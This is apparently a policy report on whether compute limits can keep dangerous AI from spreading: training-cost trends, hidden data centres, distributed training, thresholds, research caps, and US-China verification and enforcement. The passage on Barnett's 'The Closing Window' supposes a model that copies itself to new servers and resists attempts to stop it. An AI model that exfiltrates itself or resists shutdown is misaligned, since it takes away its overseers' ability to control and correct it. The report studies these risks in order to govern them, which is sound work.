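Gains in speed per watt matter more than gains in speed per dollar for finding hidden sites, because such sites are detected by their heat and power use. A rough comparison suggests that speed per watt is rising more slowly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and says the largest sites are approaching a gigawatt. If Colossus 2 draws a full gigawatt, it needs about 0.67 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with the 1 to 1.3 kilowatts usually assumed for a site filled with H100s. Newer equipment would then do 1.5 to 2 times as much per watt. Comparing one site with a rule of thumb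 is not enough to establish a yearly rate.

The savings from better chips and better methods multiply. If methods improve threefold a year and chip speed per dollar rises 49% a year, the cost of training a model of fixed capability falls by a factor of about 4.5 a year. Better methods account for most of this decline under any of the higher estimates.

### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a developer has a large "teacher" model answer many questions or complete many texts, then trains a smaller "student" model to imitate it. The student needs less training because it does not have to learn everything from raw text. Training DistilBERT, an early example, took 3% of the compute used to train its teacher, Google's BERT. Epoch AI says the student kept 97% of the teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters.

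That is about a 33-fold saving in compute for anyone who already has access to BERT, but training both models took 103% of the compute used for BERT alone. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to catch up, but it requires a capable teacher model. It does not let a developer with the same compute go beyond what the best existing models can do.

Researchers therefore disagree about whether to count distilled models. Ho and colleagues excluded them because they wanted to know how much capability a final training run produces. Scher included them because later developers will use whatever teacher models they can get. Scher's choice suits the question of how soon a second developer could match the first. In practice, distilled models are hard to separate from others because many developers do not say whether they used a teacher.

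A company can try to stop others from learning from its model by limiting who may use it, but it loses that control once it publishes the model.

### Models that anyone can download

Users of an open-weight model do not have to train it from scratch. They download a file and need only enough hardware to run the model, or to adapt it with some further training.

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The gap in scores was about 8 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Since January 2026 the average lag has been four months, slightly longer than in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so open-weight models remain close behind but are not catching up.

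The best open-weight models are too large for a home computer, but smaller ones can run on a single top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that models running on such a card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier on four measures, including tests of scientific and general knowledge. The lag may have changed since then.

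Both lags are probably longer than they look. Developers of small open models are more likely to train them for particular tests, and a model that matches an older one on a test may still do worse at long or unfamiliar work. The lags also depend on companies continuing to publish their models. If companies stopped, users would still have the old models but would have to train better ones themselves.

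### The gap between training and running

Training one of the most advanced models may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a single small cluster can run the trained model, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). A common rule of thumb explains the difference. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, while running the model takes about two per parameter for every token it reads or writes.

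Consider a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

- Training takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 26 days on 10,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed.
- A 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 1,000 = 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, less than a second's work for one H100 at that rate.

The training run therefore uses as much compute as 45 billion answers. One user can run the model on very little hardware, but a company that gives a billion answers a day would use as much compute on them in 45 days as it used on training.

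For a single user, memory is usually a tighter limit than speed. The largest open-weight models take up about 1 terabyte, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 H100s can hold one copy. Chips also have to move the parameters from memory and exchange results with one another. Epoch AI introduced a separate index for inference hardware in November 2026 because FLOP/s doesn't measure either kind of data transfer.

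Developers can use more compute to train a model so that it needs less to run. They can distil a large model into a smaller one, or train a small model for much longer than would be efficient if only training compute mattered. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can cut the compute for running a model about tenfold. Reasoning models instead use more compute when they run, which improves their answers.

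Running costs are falling quickly too. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. After allowing for competition between sellers and cheaper hardware, it attributed about threefold a year to better methods. Prices per token have fallen much faster, by 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the test, but they can be a poor guide to the cost of using a model. The small Qwen3 model in Scher's comparison cost about as much per token as its larger predecessor but generated far more tokens, so it was more expensive to use.

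### Why the leading developers keep buying more

As training has become cheaper, the leading developers have used the savings to build more capable models rather than to spend less. Epoch AI reports that the compute used to train the most advanced language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them 3.5-fold a year. Meta's Hyperion data centre should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2 today. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, doubled its shipments of them in one quarter of 2026.

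Better methods add to this growth. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the gains from cheaper chips, larger budgets and more efficient methods, and conservatively estimates that the leading developers' "effective compute" grows about 10-fold a year. The most advanced training runs are therefore getting larger and easier to detect, while the runs needed to match last year's models are shrinking.

Suppose a group's compute stays at a thousandth of what the leading developer uses today. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, the group can match today's best model in a little over six years. If they cut it to a sixteenth each year, the group needs two and a half years. The leader's compute, growing fivefold a year, would by then be about 25,000 times today's level in the slower case and 55 times in the faster one. The group would still be far behind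 the leader, but it would have a dangerous model if today's best model is already dangerous.

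## What do falling hardware needs do to enforcement through computing?

A limit on computing works only while a dangerous model requires more chips than a violator can hide. Nobody knows how many chips that is, so the example below starts from an invented number. It shows how quickly the margin could shrink but does not predict when the limit would stop working.

### A worked example

Suppose that training a model with a certain dangerous capability takes 10²⁷ FLOP today. At 40% of peak speed, a hidden site with 1,000 H100-equivalents performs about 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, which is 80 times too little. Satellites would probably miss a site of that size. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of r each year, the site catches up after

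t = log(80) ÷ log(r) years.

The table repeats the calculation for other sites, using four rates from the studies of algorithmic progress. The smallest site has 16 H100-equivalents, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility.

| H100-equivalents | Shortfall today | Years at 3-fold | Years at 6-fold | Years at 16-fold | Years at 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
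| 10,000 | 8 times | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 80 times | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 800 times | 6.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 5,000 times | 7.8 | 4.8 | 3.1 | 2.1 |

These are the times until a site can start a training run that finishes within a year, so the model could arrive up to a year later. If inspectors learned to find sites a tenth as large, they would gain only 2.1 years at the threefold rate and ten months at the 16-fold rate.

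Which column applies depends partly on whether anyone has already built the model. The 16-fold and 60-fold rates come from Scher's study of catching up with an existing capability. If a treaty stopped everyone from building the first model, violators would have nothing to copy, and the threefold and sixfold columns would be a better guide. If somebody had already published the model, the table would not apply, because a hidden site would only have to run it.

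Better chips let a violator buy more speed for the same money, though they do not change the times in the table. Suppose a budget pays for 1,000 H100s today, and speed per dollar keeps rising 49% a year. At the threefold rate, a violator with that budget would close the gap in 2.9 years instead of 4.0. But the violator would have to get the new chips, and if a register kept those out of secret sites, only better methods would help the violator.

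If new methods mainly help large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, inspectors would have more time. At the 2.1-fold yearly rate in their reconstruction, the 1,000-chip site needs 5.9 years. A treaty that stopped training runs from growing might slow progress further. But a violator's 10²⁵ FLOP run would probably still be large enough to benefit from most new methods.

Monitoring equipment could take longer than any of these times to arrive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop meters inside chips that count the operations they perform. The meters would then need another four years to become widespread. The total would be five and a half to eight years, and older chips in hidden sites would still have no meters. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*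 (2024), which argues for governing AI through hardware, also says that progress in hardware and software will erode many of the mechanisms over time.

### Training spread over several sites

A cap on cluster size works best if the chips training a large model have to be in one place. Developers can now spread them across several sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model on a different share of the data, and the sites combine their results at intervals. This used to require extremely fast links between sites, but *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that newer methods often cut the communication by a factor of as much as 500.

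Distributed training can be run by a single company that coordinates several of its own data centres, or by a group of volunteers who pool their chips without anyone in charge. Large companies already train across their own sites, mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity at one. Start-ups pursuing the volunteer approach have trained models with about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. Those models did worse on tests than others of similar size, though their developers were mostly trying to show that the method could work.

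Distributed training does not reduce the total compute a model needs. In the worked example, a violator who wanted the model within a year would need 80,000 H100-equivalents, whether in one building or in 80 sites of 1,000. Each small site would be harder to find, but the violator would have to keep all 80 secret. If each had an independent 2% chance of discovery during the year, investigators would have an 80% chance of finding at least one. The violator would also have to obtain 80,000 chips without anyone noticing, so chip tracking matters more as cluster limits weaken.

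*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly expects limits on cluster size or on the speed of links between chips to bring modest benefits in the near term, and recommends them only alongside measures that track or cap total compute over time. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their maximum size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, but warns that a skilled violator might evade the providers' checks. Kryś, Sharma and Egan still expect export controls to matter, because the developers with the most chips will keep their advantage and can adopt the same methods.

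### Running a model for longer

A developer can also make a model more capable by using more compute each time it answers a question, and training thresholds do not count this compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates this with hypothetical figures, in which a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass but only 10²⁴ if it works much longer on each answer. If such a hundredfold saving were possible in the worked example, the 1,000-chip site could train a good enough model today.

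In exchange for the saving, the site would then need more compute each time it used the model. At 40% of peak speed, it could produce roughly 173 million 1,000-token answers a day with a 100-billion-parameter model. If each answer took 10,000 times as much compute, it could produce about 17,000 a day. That might be plenty for a small group with one harmful project, but not for a company with millions of customers.

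Developers also cannot extend this method indefinitely. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that the gains level off until researchers find ways to go further. A model of GPT-4's level, given 100,000 times its usual compute, might be unable to make good use of most of it. Barnett adds that dangerous amounts of inference may require large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring.

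Governments could count inference towards the threshold, but then whether a model exceeded the limit would depend on how people used it, and governments would have to monitor that use. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and found that 15 could build on technology already in commercial use. None was adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. These ratings are largely one researcher's judgement. A second person checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

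### How governments could lose the choice

Governments that do not want to restrict AI today may still want to be able to do so later. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett examines what could take that option away. He works at MIRI, and the restrictions he has in mind resemble its draft treaty. He describes 15 pathways to losing the option and judges how hard each would be to reverse:

| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
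|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Violators defeat chip monitoring |
| Training thresholds | Better methods; new kinds of AI and longer inference | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | None |
| Dangerous models | Development; release; release of models that can operate on their own | None | None |
| Politics | None | Dependence on AI and public support for it; shifts in world power | AI companies' influence; refusal of inspections; weak deterrence |

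Barnett's text is more pessimistic than the table about the spread of AI chips. He writes that if they spread widely enough, the result might be effectively irreversible.

The irreversible list includes better methods because nobody can make researchers forget them, and dangerous models because no state could prove that it had deleted every copy. Ordinary training puts copies of the model on many chips and saves earlier versions, and the developer might secretly extract another copy. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to monitor inference as well as training, even on small clusters. If the model could copy itself to new servers and resist attempts to stop it, governments would have few good options. He mentions a RAND report that discusses shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude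 electromagnetic pulses, and even those measures might fail.

The pathways also make one another worse. A chip that governments have lost track of becomes more dangerous as methods improve, because its owner can do more with it. States that expect a ban may stockpile chips before it begins, which would make the ban harder to verify.

Barnett thinks nobody can tell in advance when the option will be gone, so governments should act early. His recommendations include location checks that owners cannot turn off, encouraging small buyers to rent computing instead of owning chips, and keeping chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections. He describes the costs as relatively small but does not estimate them, and he attaches no probabilities to the pathways. His argument best supports cheap preparations that would be useful under many policies. It supports an immediate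 ban less strongly, since a government would also have to weigh the benefits it was giving up.

### Does more compute mean more danger?

These calculations all assume that training compute is a reasonable guide to what a model can do. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called compute thresholds as governments were then using them "shortsighted and likely to fail". She pointed out that Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. She added that no government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP over some other number, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of personal data, occur in models far below either threshold.

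Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, an AI developer, when she wrote the essay. Cohere's policy paper *The Limits of Thresholds* draws on it and recommends thresholds that change over time. The company has an interest in how governments write such rules, but anyone can check the evidence. A bigger weakness is that her best examples compare newer small models with older large ones. They show that methods and data improved over time, which is a good reason to update a threshold, but they are weaker evidence that compute matters little among models built at the same time.

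Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, reply that Hooker overlooks what thresholds are for. They agree that compute is a crude measure of risk, so they would use it as a first filter and not as the only basis for deciding which restrictions a model needs. A developer whose model crosses the threshold has to notify the government and test the model, and the test results help determine what happens next. Compute suits this because developers can estimate it before training begins, it is easy to calculate, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it. Tests of a finished model are a better guide to danger but come much later.

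*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that thresholds may be the only workable measure until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI systems well. If a law only requires developers to register, the harm from setting the threshold too low is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork.

This is a convincing defence of the European, Californian and New York laws, but it does not apply to a treaty that bans training above a threshold. Under a ban, the filter is also the final decision. A threshold set too low bans harmless and perhaps useful models, and one set too high permits dangerous ones. Hooker's objections are therefore stronger against MIRI's draft treaty than against the laws she was writing about. But a ban cannot rely on testing finished models, because by then the developer may have copied the file. Stopping a dangerous model before it exists requires measuring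 something in advance, and nobody has proposed a clearly better measure than compute.

Heim and Koessler's advice to count only the main training run has become harder to defend. They gave it because later improvements usually took about 1% as much compute as that run, and at most about 14%. Developers have since spent more compute on this later stage, so leaving it out would understate the total by more than it did in 2024. It could also miss a large jump in capability, since Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these improvements can raise a model's abilities as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

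### Why new dangers appear first at the largest sites

Cheaper training helps the leading developers as well as those trying to catch up. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the relationship as

performance = f(h(investment)).

Here h converts money into compute and depends on the price of chips, while f converts compute into performance and depends on the quality of methods. As both improve, a developer can reach the same performance for less money, which is called the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A developer who spends as much as before gets better performance, which is called the performance effect. Both ideas come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them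 to training data.

The biggest spenders therefore usually reach a new capability first, followed by smaller companies and then individuals. Governments that watch only the largest clusters would thus see most new dangers before they spread. They could use the time in between to prepare, for instance by having the leading developers find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

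Pilz and colleagues describe several situations in which this lead matters less. In some fields performance reaches a ceiling, as it did for programs that read handwritten digits, and smaller developers then catch up. Attack may also be easier than defence, so a better biology model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly worse one. Some dangerous capabilities may first appear in specialised models that need little compute. The leader can also lose its advantage suddenly if it publishes its model or a spy steals it.

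The argument therefore supports monitoring the largest developers, but it gives little support to a permanent ban. In the worked example, a treaty would keep law-abiding developers just below the dangerous capability while the access effect continued elsewhere. After four years at the threefold rate, the 1,000-chip site could start training a model that the treaty prohibited, and defenders would have no better model to use against it. Pilz and colleagues say that a long pause would need global coordination and strict oversight of computing, and that full control might still be impossible.

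### Lowering the threshold

The obvious remedy is to lower the limit as methods improve. Over four years in the worked example, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁷ FLOP to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ at the threefold rate, and to about 1.5 × 10²² at the 16-fold rate.

A lower limit covers more developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 81 models will have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train and 165 more than 10²⁵ (median projections). Lowering a threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP would roughly double the number of models covered. Regulators could manage that increase if the rule only required reports, though the number would keep growing even if the threshold stayed the same. Under a ban, each reduction would also forbid training runs that had been legal the year before.

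Finding violators is harder than writing a lower threshold into a treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the threshold falls. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest that satellites can reliably pick out, performs 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Below that level, inspectors would depend on chip records, informants and intelligence.

Hooker proposes a threshold that automatically adjusts to cover a fixed percentage of the models released each year, ranked by their properties. This would keep the number of regulated models manageable and focus attention on the newest dangers. But the threshold would rise as the leading models grew, so models with last year's dangerous capabilities could fall below it just as more developers became able to build them. Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise a threshold, for example if tests show that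 the models above it are harmless. The choice between raising and lowering the threshold depends on whether a government wants to study the most advanced models or keep a particular capability from spreading.

### Restricting research

Governments could instead try to slow improvement in AI methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 measures that could help. One is to station auditors permanently at leading AI companies, as the United States has done with inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978. Another is to pay whistleblowers. An American programme for people who report financial crimes offers them 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The list also includes automatic review of companies' code, monitoring software on researchers' work computers, and lie detectors, whose reliability scientists have not established.

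The main weakness is that much research needs little hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes a cluster of eight H100s, enough for about half of the innovations in Barnett's 2025 study, as effectively undetectable. Researchers would be easier to catch when they tested their ideas at larger scale. Developers report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project that skipped the larger tests would waste effort on methods that fail at scale.

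The paper guesses that criminal penalties and social stigma would cut worldwide effort on the most advanced AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, and calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a fall to 10% would extend the four years in the worked example to 40. But the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas, and if they kept up half the previous pace, the four years would become eight.

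AI systems may soon do much of this research themselves, which would make rules for human researchers less effective. A program is easy to copy and harder to find than a person, but governments would face fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring it closely. Restrictions would also hold back beneficial uses even if everyone obeyed them, because a method that makes AI more capable in general can help a hospital as much as a weapons laboratory.

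### Capping compute for research

A cap on computing might slow research without anyone judging which ideas to forbid. In a 2025 study, Barnett considered limits on the hardware a research group may own and on the total operations it may perform in a given period. Capping hardware at eight H100s, or operations at the compute used to train GPT-2, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations he studied. A quarter of the innovations required almost no computing to test, typically because they performed the same mathematics more efficiently.

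Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically, and that American export controls probably do not prevent rival countries from discovering better methods. Researchers could also adapt to a cap by running smaller experiments and abandoning failures sooner. However, a count of innovations does not measure how much each contributed. If the half that needed more hardware included the most valuable ones, a cap would slow progress by more than the count suggests.

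Caps may become more effective as research needs more computing. If past trends continue to 2028, the typical innovation will come from a group with the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. Among innovations that need significant computing, the typical one will require experiments totaling about 10²⁴ FLOP. But these figures reflect what researchers use when chips are plentiful, and researchers might manage with much less.

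### Regulating developers and capabilities

Governments could also rely less on compute and more on what a model can do. Hooker suggests an index that combines several measures of performance. Heim and Koessler would keep the compute threshold and add capability tests, or a count of users to identify the models most people depend on. Capability tests remain useful as methods improve, because a model that fails a safety test is dangerous however little compute its developer used. But testing requires skilled evaluators, and Hooker says governments severely lack them. Tests can also miss abilities that users discover later.

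Rules for developers also depend on knowing who the developers are. An inspector can ask a company with customers and investors for its test results, but a secret military project will not hand them over. A treaty between rivals therefore cannot rely on these rules in place of a search for hidden sites. The rules are better suited to domestic law, where the government can punish a company for a false report.

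If a dangerous capability spreads, governments can still control other things people would need to cause harm. Pilz and colleagues mention restrictions on laboratory equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop someone from making a pathogen even if they had learned how from a model. These controls would keep working however cheap training became. They would not help against a model that was dangerous without human misuse. Pilz and colleagues think governments may need a way to stop the development of such a model altogether.

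## Would states accept such monitoring and act on its findings?

However good monitoring is, governments have to decide how much doubt about a rival's compliance they can accept. This was the issue in the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have visited the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven.

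A hypothetical example shows how much the difference between three and seven visits mattered. Suppose seismometers recorded 50 unexplained tremors in a year, five of which were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random. They would have a 28% chance of reaching at least one test site with three visits and a 55% chance with seven. Suppose also that they recognised every test site they visited and that a penalty always followed. With three visits, the penalty would have to exceed 2.6 times the gain from cheating to deter it, while with seven it would have to exceed only 0.8 times the gain.

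Whether 28% or 55% was enough depended on how much a few secret tests would help the Soviet Union, how severely the United States would respond, and how much Moscow feared that inspectors would spy. According to Daley's article in War on the Rocks, the two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty wording. The treaty they signed that August left out underground tests, and the two countries later carried out more than a thousand of them.

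### When would an agreement suit both countries?

The United States and China could agree to warn each other about very large training runs without capping them. Daley thinks both might want such warnings if they expected AI development to continue and doubted that a small lead would last. They would also have to believe that the harm from an emergency effort to catch up after a surprise would outweigh the benefits of secrecy. But a government that expects its lead to become permanent has little reason to warn its rival. Cold War treaties rested partly on both sides accepting that neither could escape the other's weapons, and there may be no such balance with AI.

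Even a short lead may seem worth protecting. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that a few months could matter a great deal if progress at the leading companies speeds up. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, both governments may expect to win.

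Some invented values show why that matters. Suppose a country values winning the race at 10, losing it at −5, and a limit on both sides at 3. If it gives itself a probability q of winning, it expects the race to be worth

10 × q − 5 × (1 − q).

A country prefers the limit as long as q, its estimate of its own chance of winning the race, is below 53%. In an even race, both countries would sign. If each put its own chances at 60%, neither would, although they could not both be right. Suppose the race could also end in a disaster in which both countries would lose 20, and that the limit would prevent it. Even at 60% confidence, both would prefer the limit if they thought the chance of disaster was above about 4%. Whether a limit is possible therefore depends heavily on how dangerous each government thinks advanced AI is, as well as on who is ahead.

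Some dangers would threaten both the United States and China, whichever led in AI. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, points out that a government could mistake an AI-related cyber incident for a deliberate attack, and that AI might help small groups make biological weapons. The two governments do not have to trust each other to want to reduce these dangers. In a discussion published by Brookings (2026), Edelman, a participant, made the same point about the unofficial talks that Brookings, a US think tank, and Tsinghua have led for seven years.

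### What the two governments have agreed

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had publicly committed to a limit on AI computing or to inspections by the other. Trump and Xi did agree to start an official dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that the two governments' only previous official dialogue on AI took place in May 2024.

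After a summit in Washington that September, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" for AI. The next round of talks was due in November, but there appear to be no public reports that it took place.

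The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that Washington also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

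Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed AI should never take major military action on its own. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that they have yet to decide which actions count as major. The understanding may still influence military planning, but neither side could prove a breach.

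The American position on regulating AI is unclear. Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but after the Shenzhen meeting he said that both he and Xi want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Days before the meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to American chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Chinese officials can reasonably wonder whether American monitoring of chips is meant to prevent accidents or to keep China behind.

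### The White House accord

The most detailed official commitments on AI safety in the United States come from companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord that Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. Each company promised four things:

- controls to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking
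- an internal team to check that these controls work
- assessments by an independent outside auditor
- a committee of independent board members to oversee the rest

The accord is not a law. It doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing models, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies would hire their auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports.

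None of these promises limits computing or gives another country access to a data centre. The accord could still help with an international agreement, because companies would get used to keeping records and admitting auditors. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the incident channel to work, both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on.

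### What researchers propose

Researchers in both countries have gone further than their governments. On 24 November 2026, twelve authors from the United States, China and elsewhere published a joint paper on verifying AI commitments, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper, which commits neither government to anything, examines how to turn general goals into specific claims that the other side can check. They discuss three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, which they consider complementary but not equally mature. They acknowledge that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies.

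Other proposals focus on exchanges that would reveal little. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, suggests that the United States and China share ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes creating a coordinating group, with subgroups of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists, and adapting existing defence channels for military incidents. The newsletter aisafetychina quotes a Chinese expert who calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and prefers cooperation on narrow areas of shared risk.

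McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the current relationship allows. The official record so far supports this view. Both governments have accepted talks and incident warnings, which involve little sacrifice, but neither has accepted a limit that would require inspectors.

### Who would respond to a breach?

If the two countries signed a treaty with limits, they would need to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. Daley suggests a jointly run technical secretariat that would compare records of chip use with lists of chips and ask for access when the two did not match. MIRI's draft treaty would instead create a council led by the United States and China, so the two countries with the most chips would also have the most say over violations.

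The table compares the main responses. The times are rough judgements.

| Response | Who decides | Time to take effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection at a state's request | A council of members | Days | States avoid making accusations |
| Inspection triggered by data | Nobody, if the rule is automatic | Days | The host can still refuse entry |
| Sanctions | The Security Council or individual states | Months or years | Vetoes, and costs to those who impose them |
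| Denial of new chips | Governments of supplier countries | Months or years | Existing chips keep running |
| Sabotage or military attack | Individual states | Hours or days | War, and loss of access for inspectors |

Inspectors may need to arrive faster than any existing treaty requires. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a challenge inspection can keep inspectors out for about five days after the first notice. In that time, 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than MIRI's draft treaty would allow for a whole training run. The same chips would need more than nine months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so the delay would matter much less if the limit were that high.

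An automatic trigger for inspections, like the one Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose, would save time, but a cheating state could disconnect its monitoring equipment and blame a fault. The treaty would therefore also have to treat a long loss of data as a reason to inspect, and inspectors would have to tolerate many false alarms from ordinary breakdowns.

#### Vetoes and allies

A great power can protect itself or an ally if punishment requires its vote. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided this problem through a procedure called snapback. Any of the other parties could report a serious breach to the Security Council, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

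Britain, France and Germany used snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month. Russia and China declared the move invalid. The rule prevented them from blocking the decision, but they could still refuse to carry it out. An AI treaty could copy the rule but would probably face the same problem.

The United States and China would be even harder to punish than Iran, though each could hurt the other. The United States can restrict sales of chips and the machines that make them, and China can restrict exports of rare earth metals, as it did in 2025. But each would have to weigh punishing an AI breach against its other interests. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A government trying to extend such a truce might prefer to overlook ambiguous evidence.

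Otherwise, the injured country will most likely leave the treaty and resume its own development. Iklé's objection to restorative responses applies here. If the violator has gained a lead of several months, the injured country does not get that time back. The threat of withdrawal deters only if the violator fears a renewed race more than it values the lead.

#### Chips and force

Refusing to sell new chips would work best against countries that can't make their own. Suppose a country's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI says quarterly sales have been growing. If suppliers cut the country off, after a year it would have 40% of the computing power it had expected. That would hold back its next project, but the cluster used to break the rules could keep running. A supplier might also make an exception for an ally, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group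 did for India.

At the extreme, a state could sabotage or bomb a data centre. Large sites are easy to find and hard to protect, so the threat would be believable against a weak country. Against China or the United States, an attack could start a war between nuclear powers. It would also come too late if the developer had already copied the model. As with the attacks on Iran, inspectors could lose their access, and other countries could become less willing to reveal where their sites are.

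### Objections and replies

Many objections to monitoring concern the commercial and military secrets it could expose. Devices that report only whether a site is complying would help, but Daley warns that revealing less leaves more doubt, which domestic opponents of the treaty can use to demand more access. The safest response is to begin with information that rivals can share at little risk. RAND considers exchanges about risk management frameworks less likely to help China's AI industry than technical cooperation. These exchanges would accustom rivals to regular contact, though they could not verify a cap.

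Monitoring could also give too much power to whoever runs it. An agency able to shut down data centres or withdraw a chip's licence could use that power against political opponents or business competitors. Limits on its authority, such as independent courts and joint control by rival states, would reduce the danger. A high computing threshold for monitoring would also help, because inspectors would then watch only the largest data centres. The objection becomes more serious as AI development needs less hardware, because each lowering of the threshold brings more people under surveillance.

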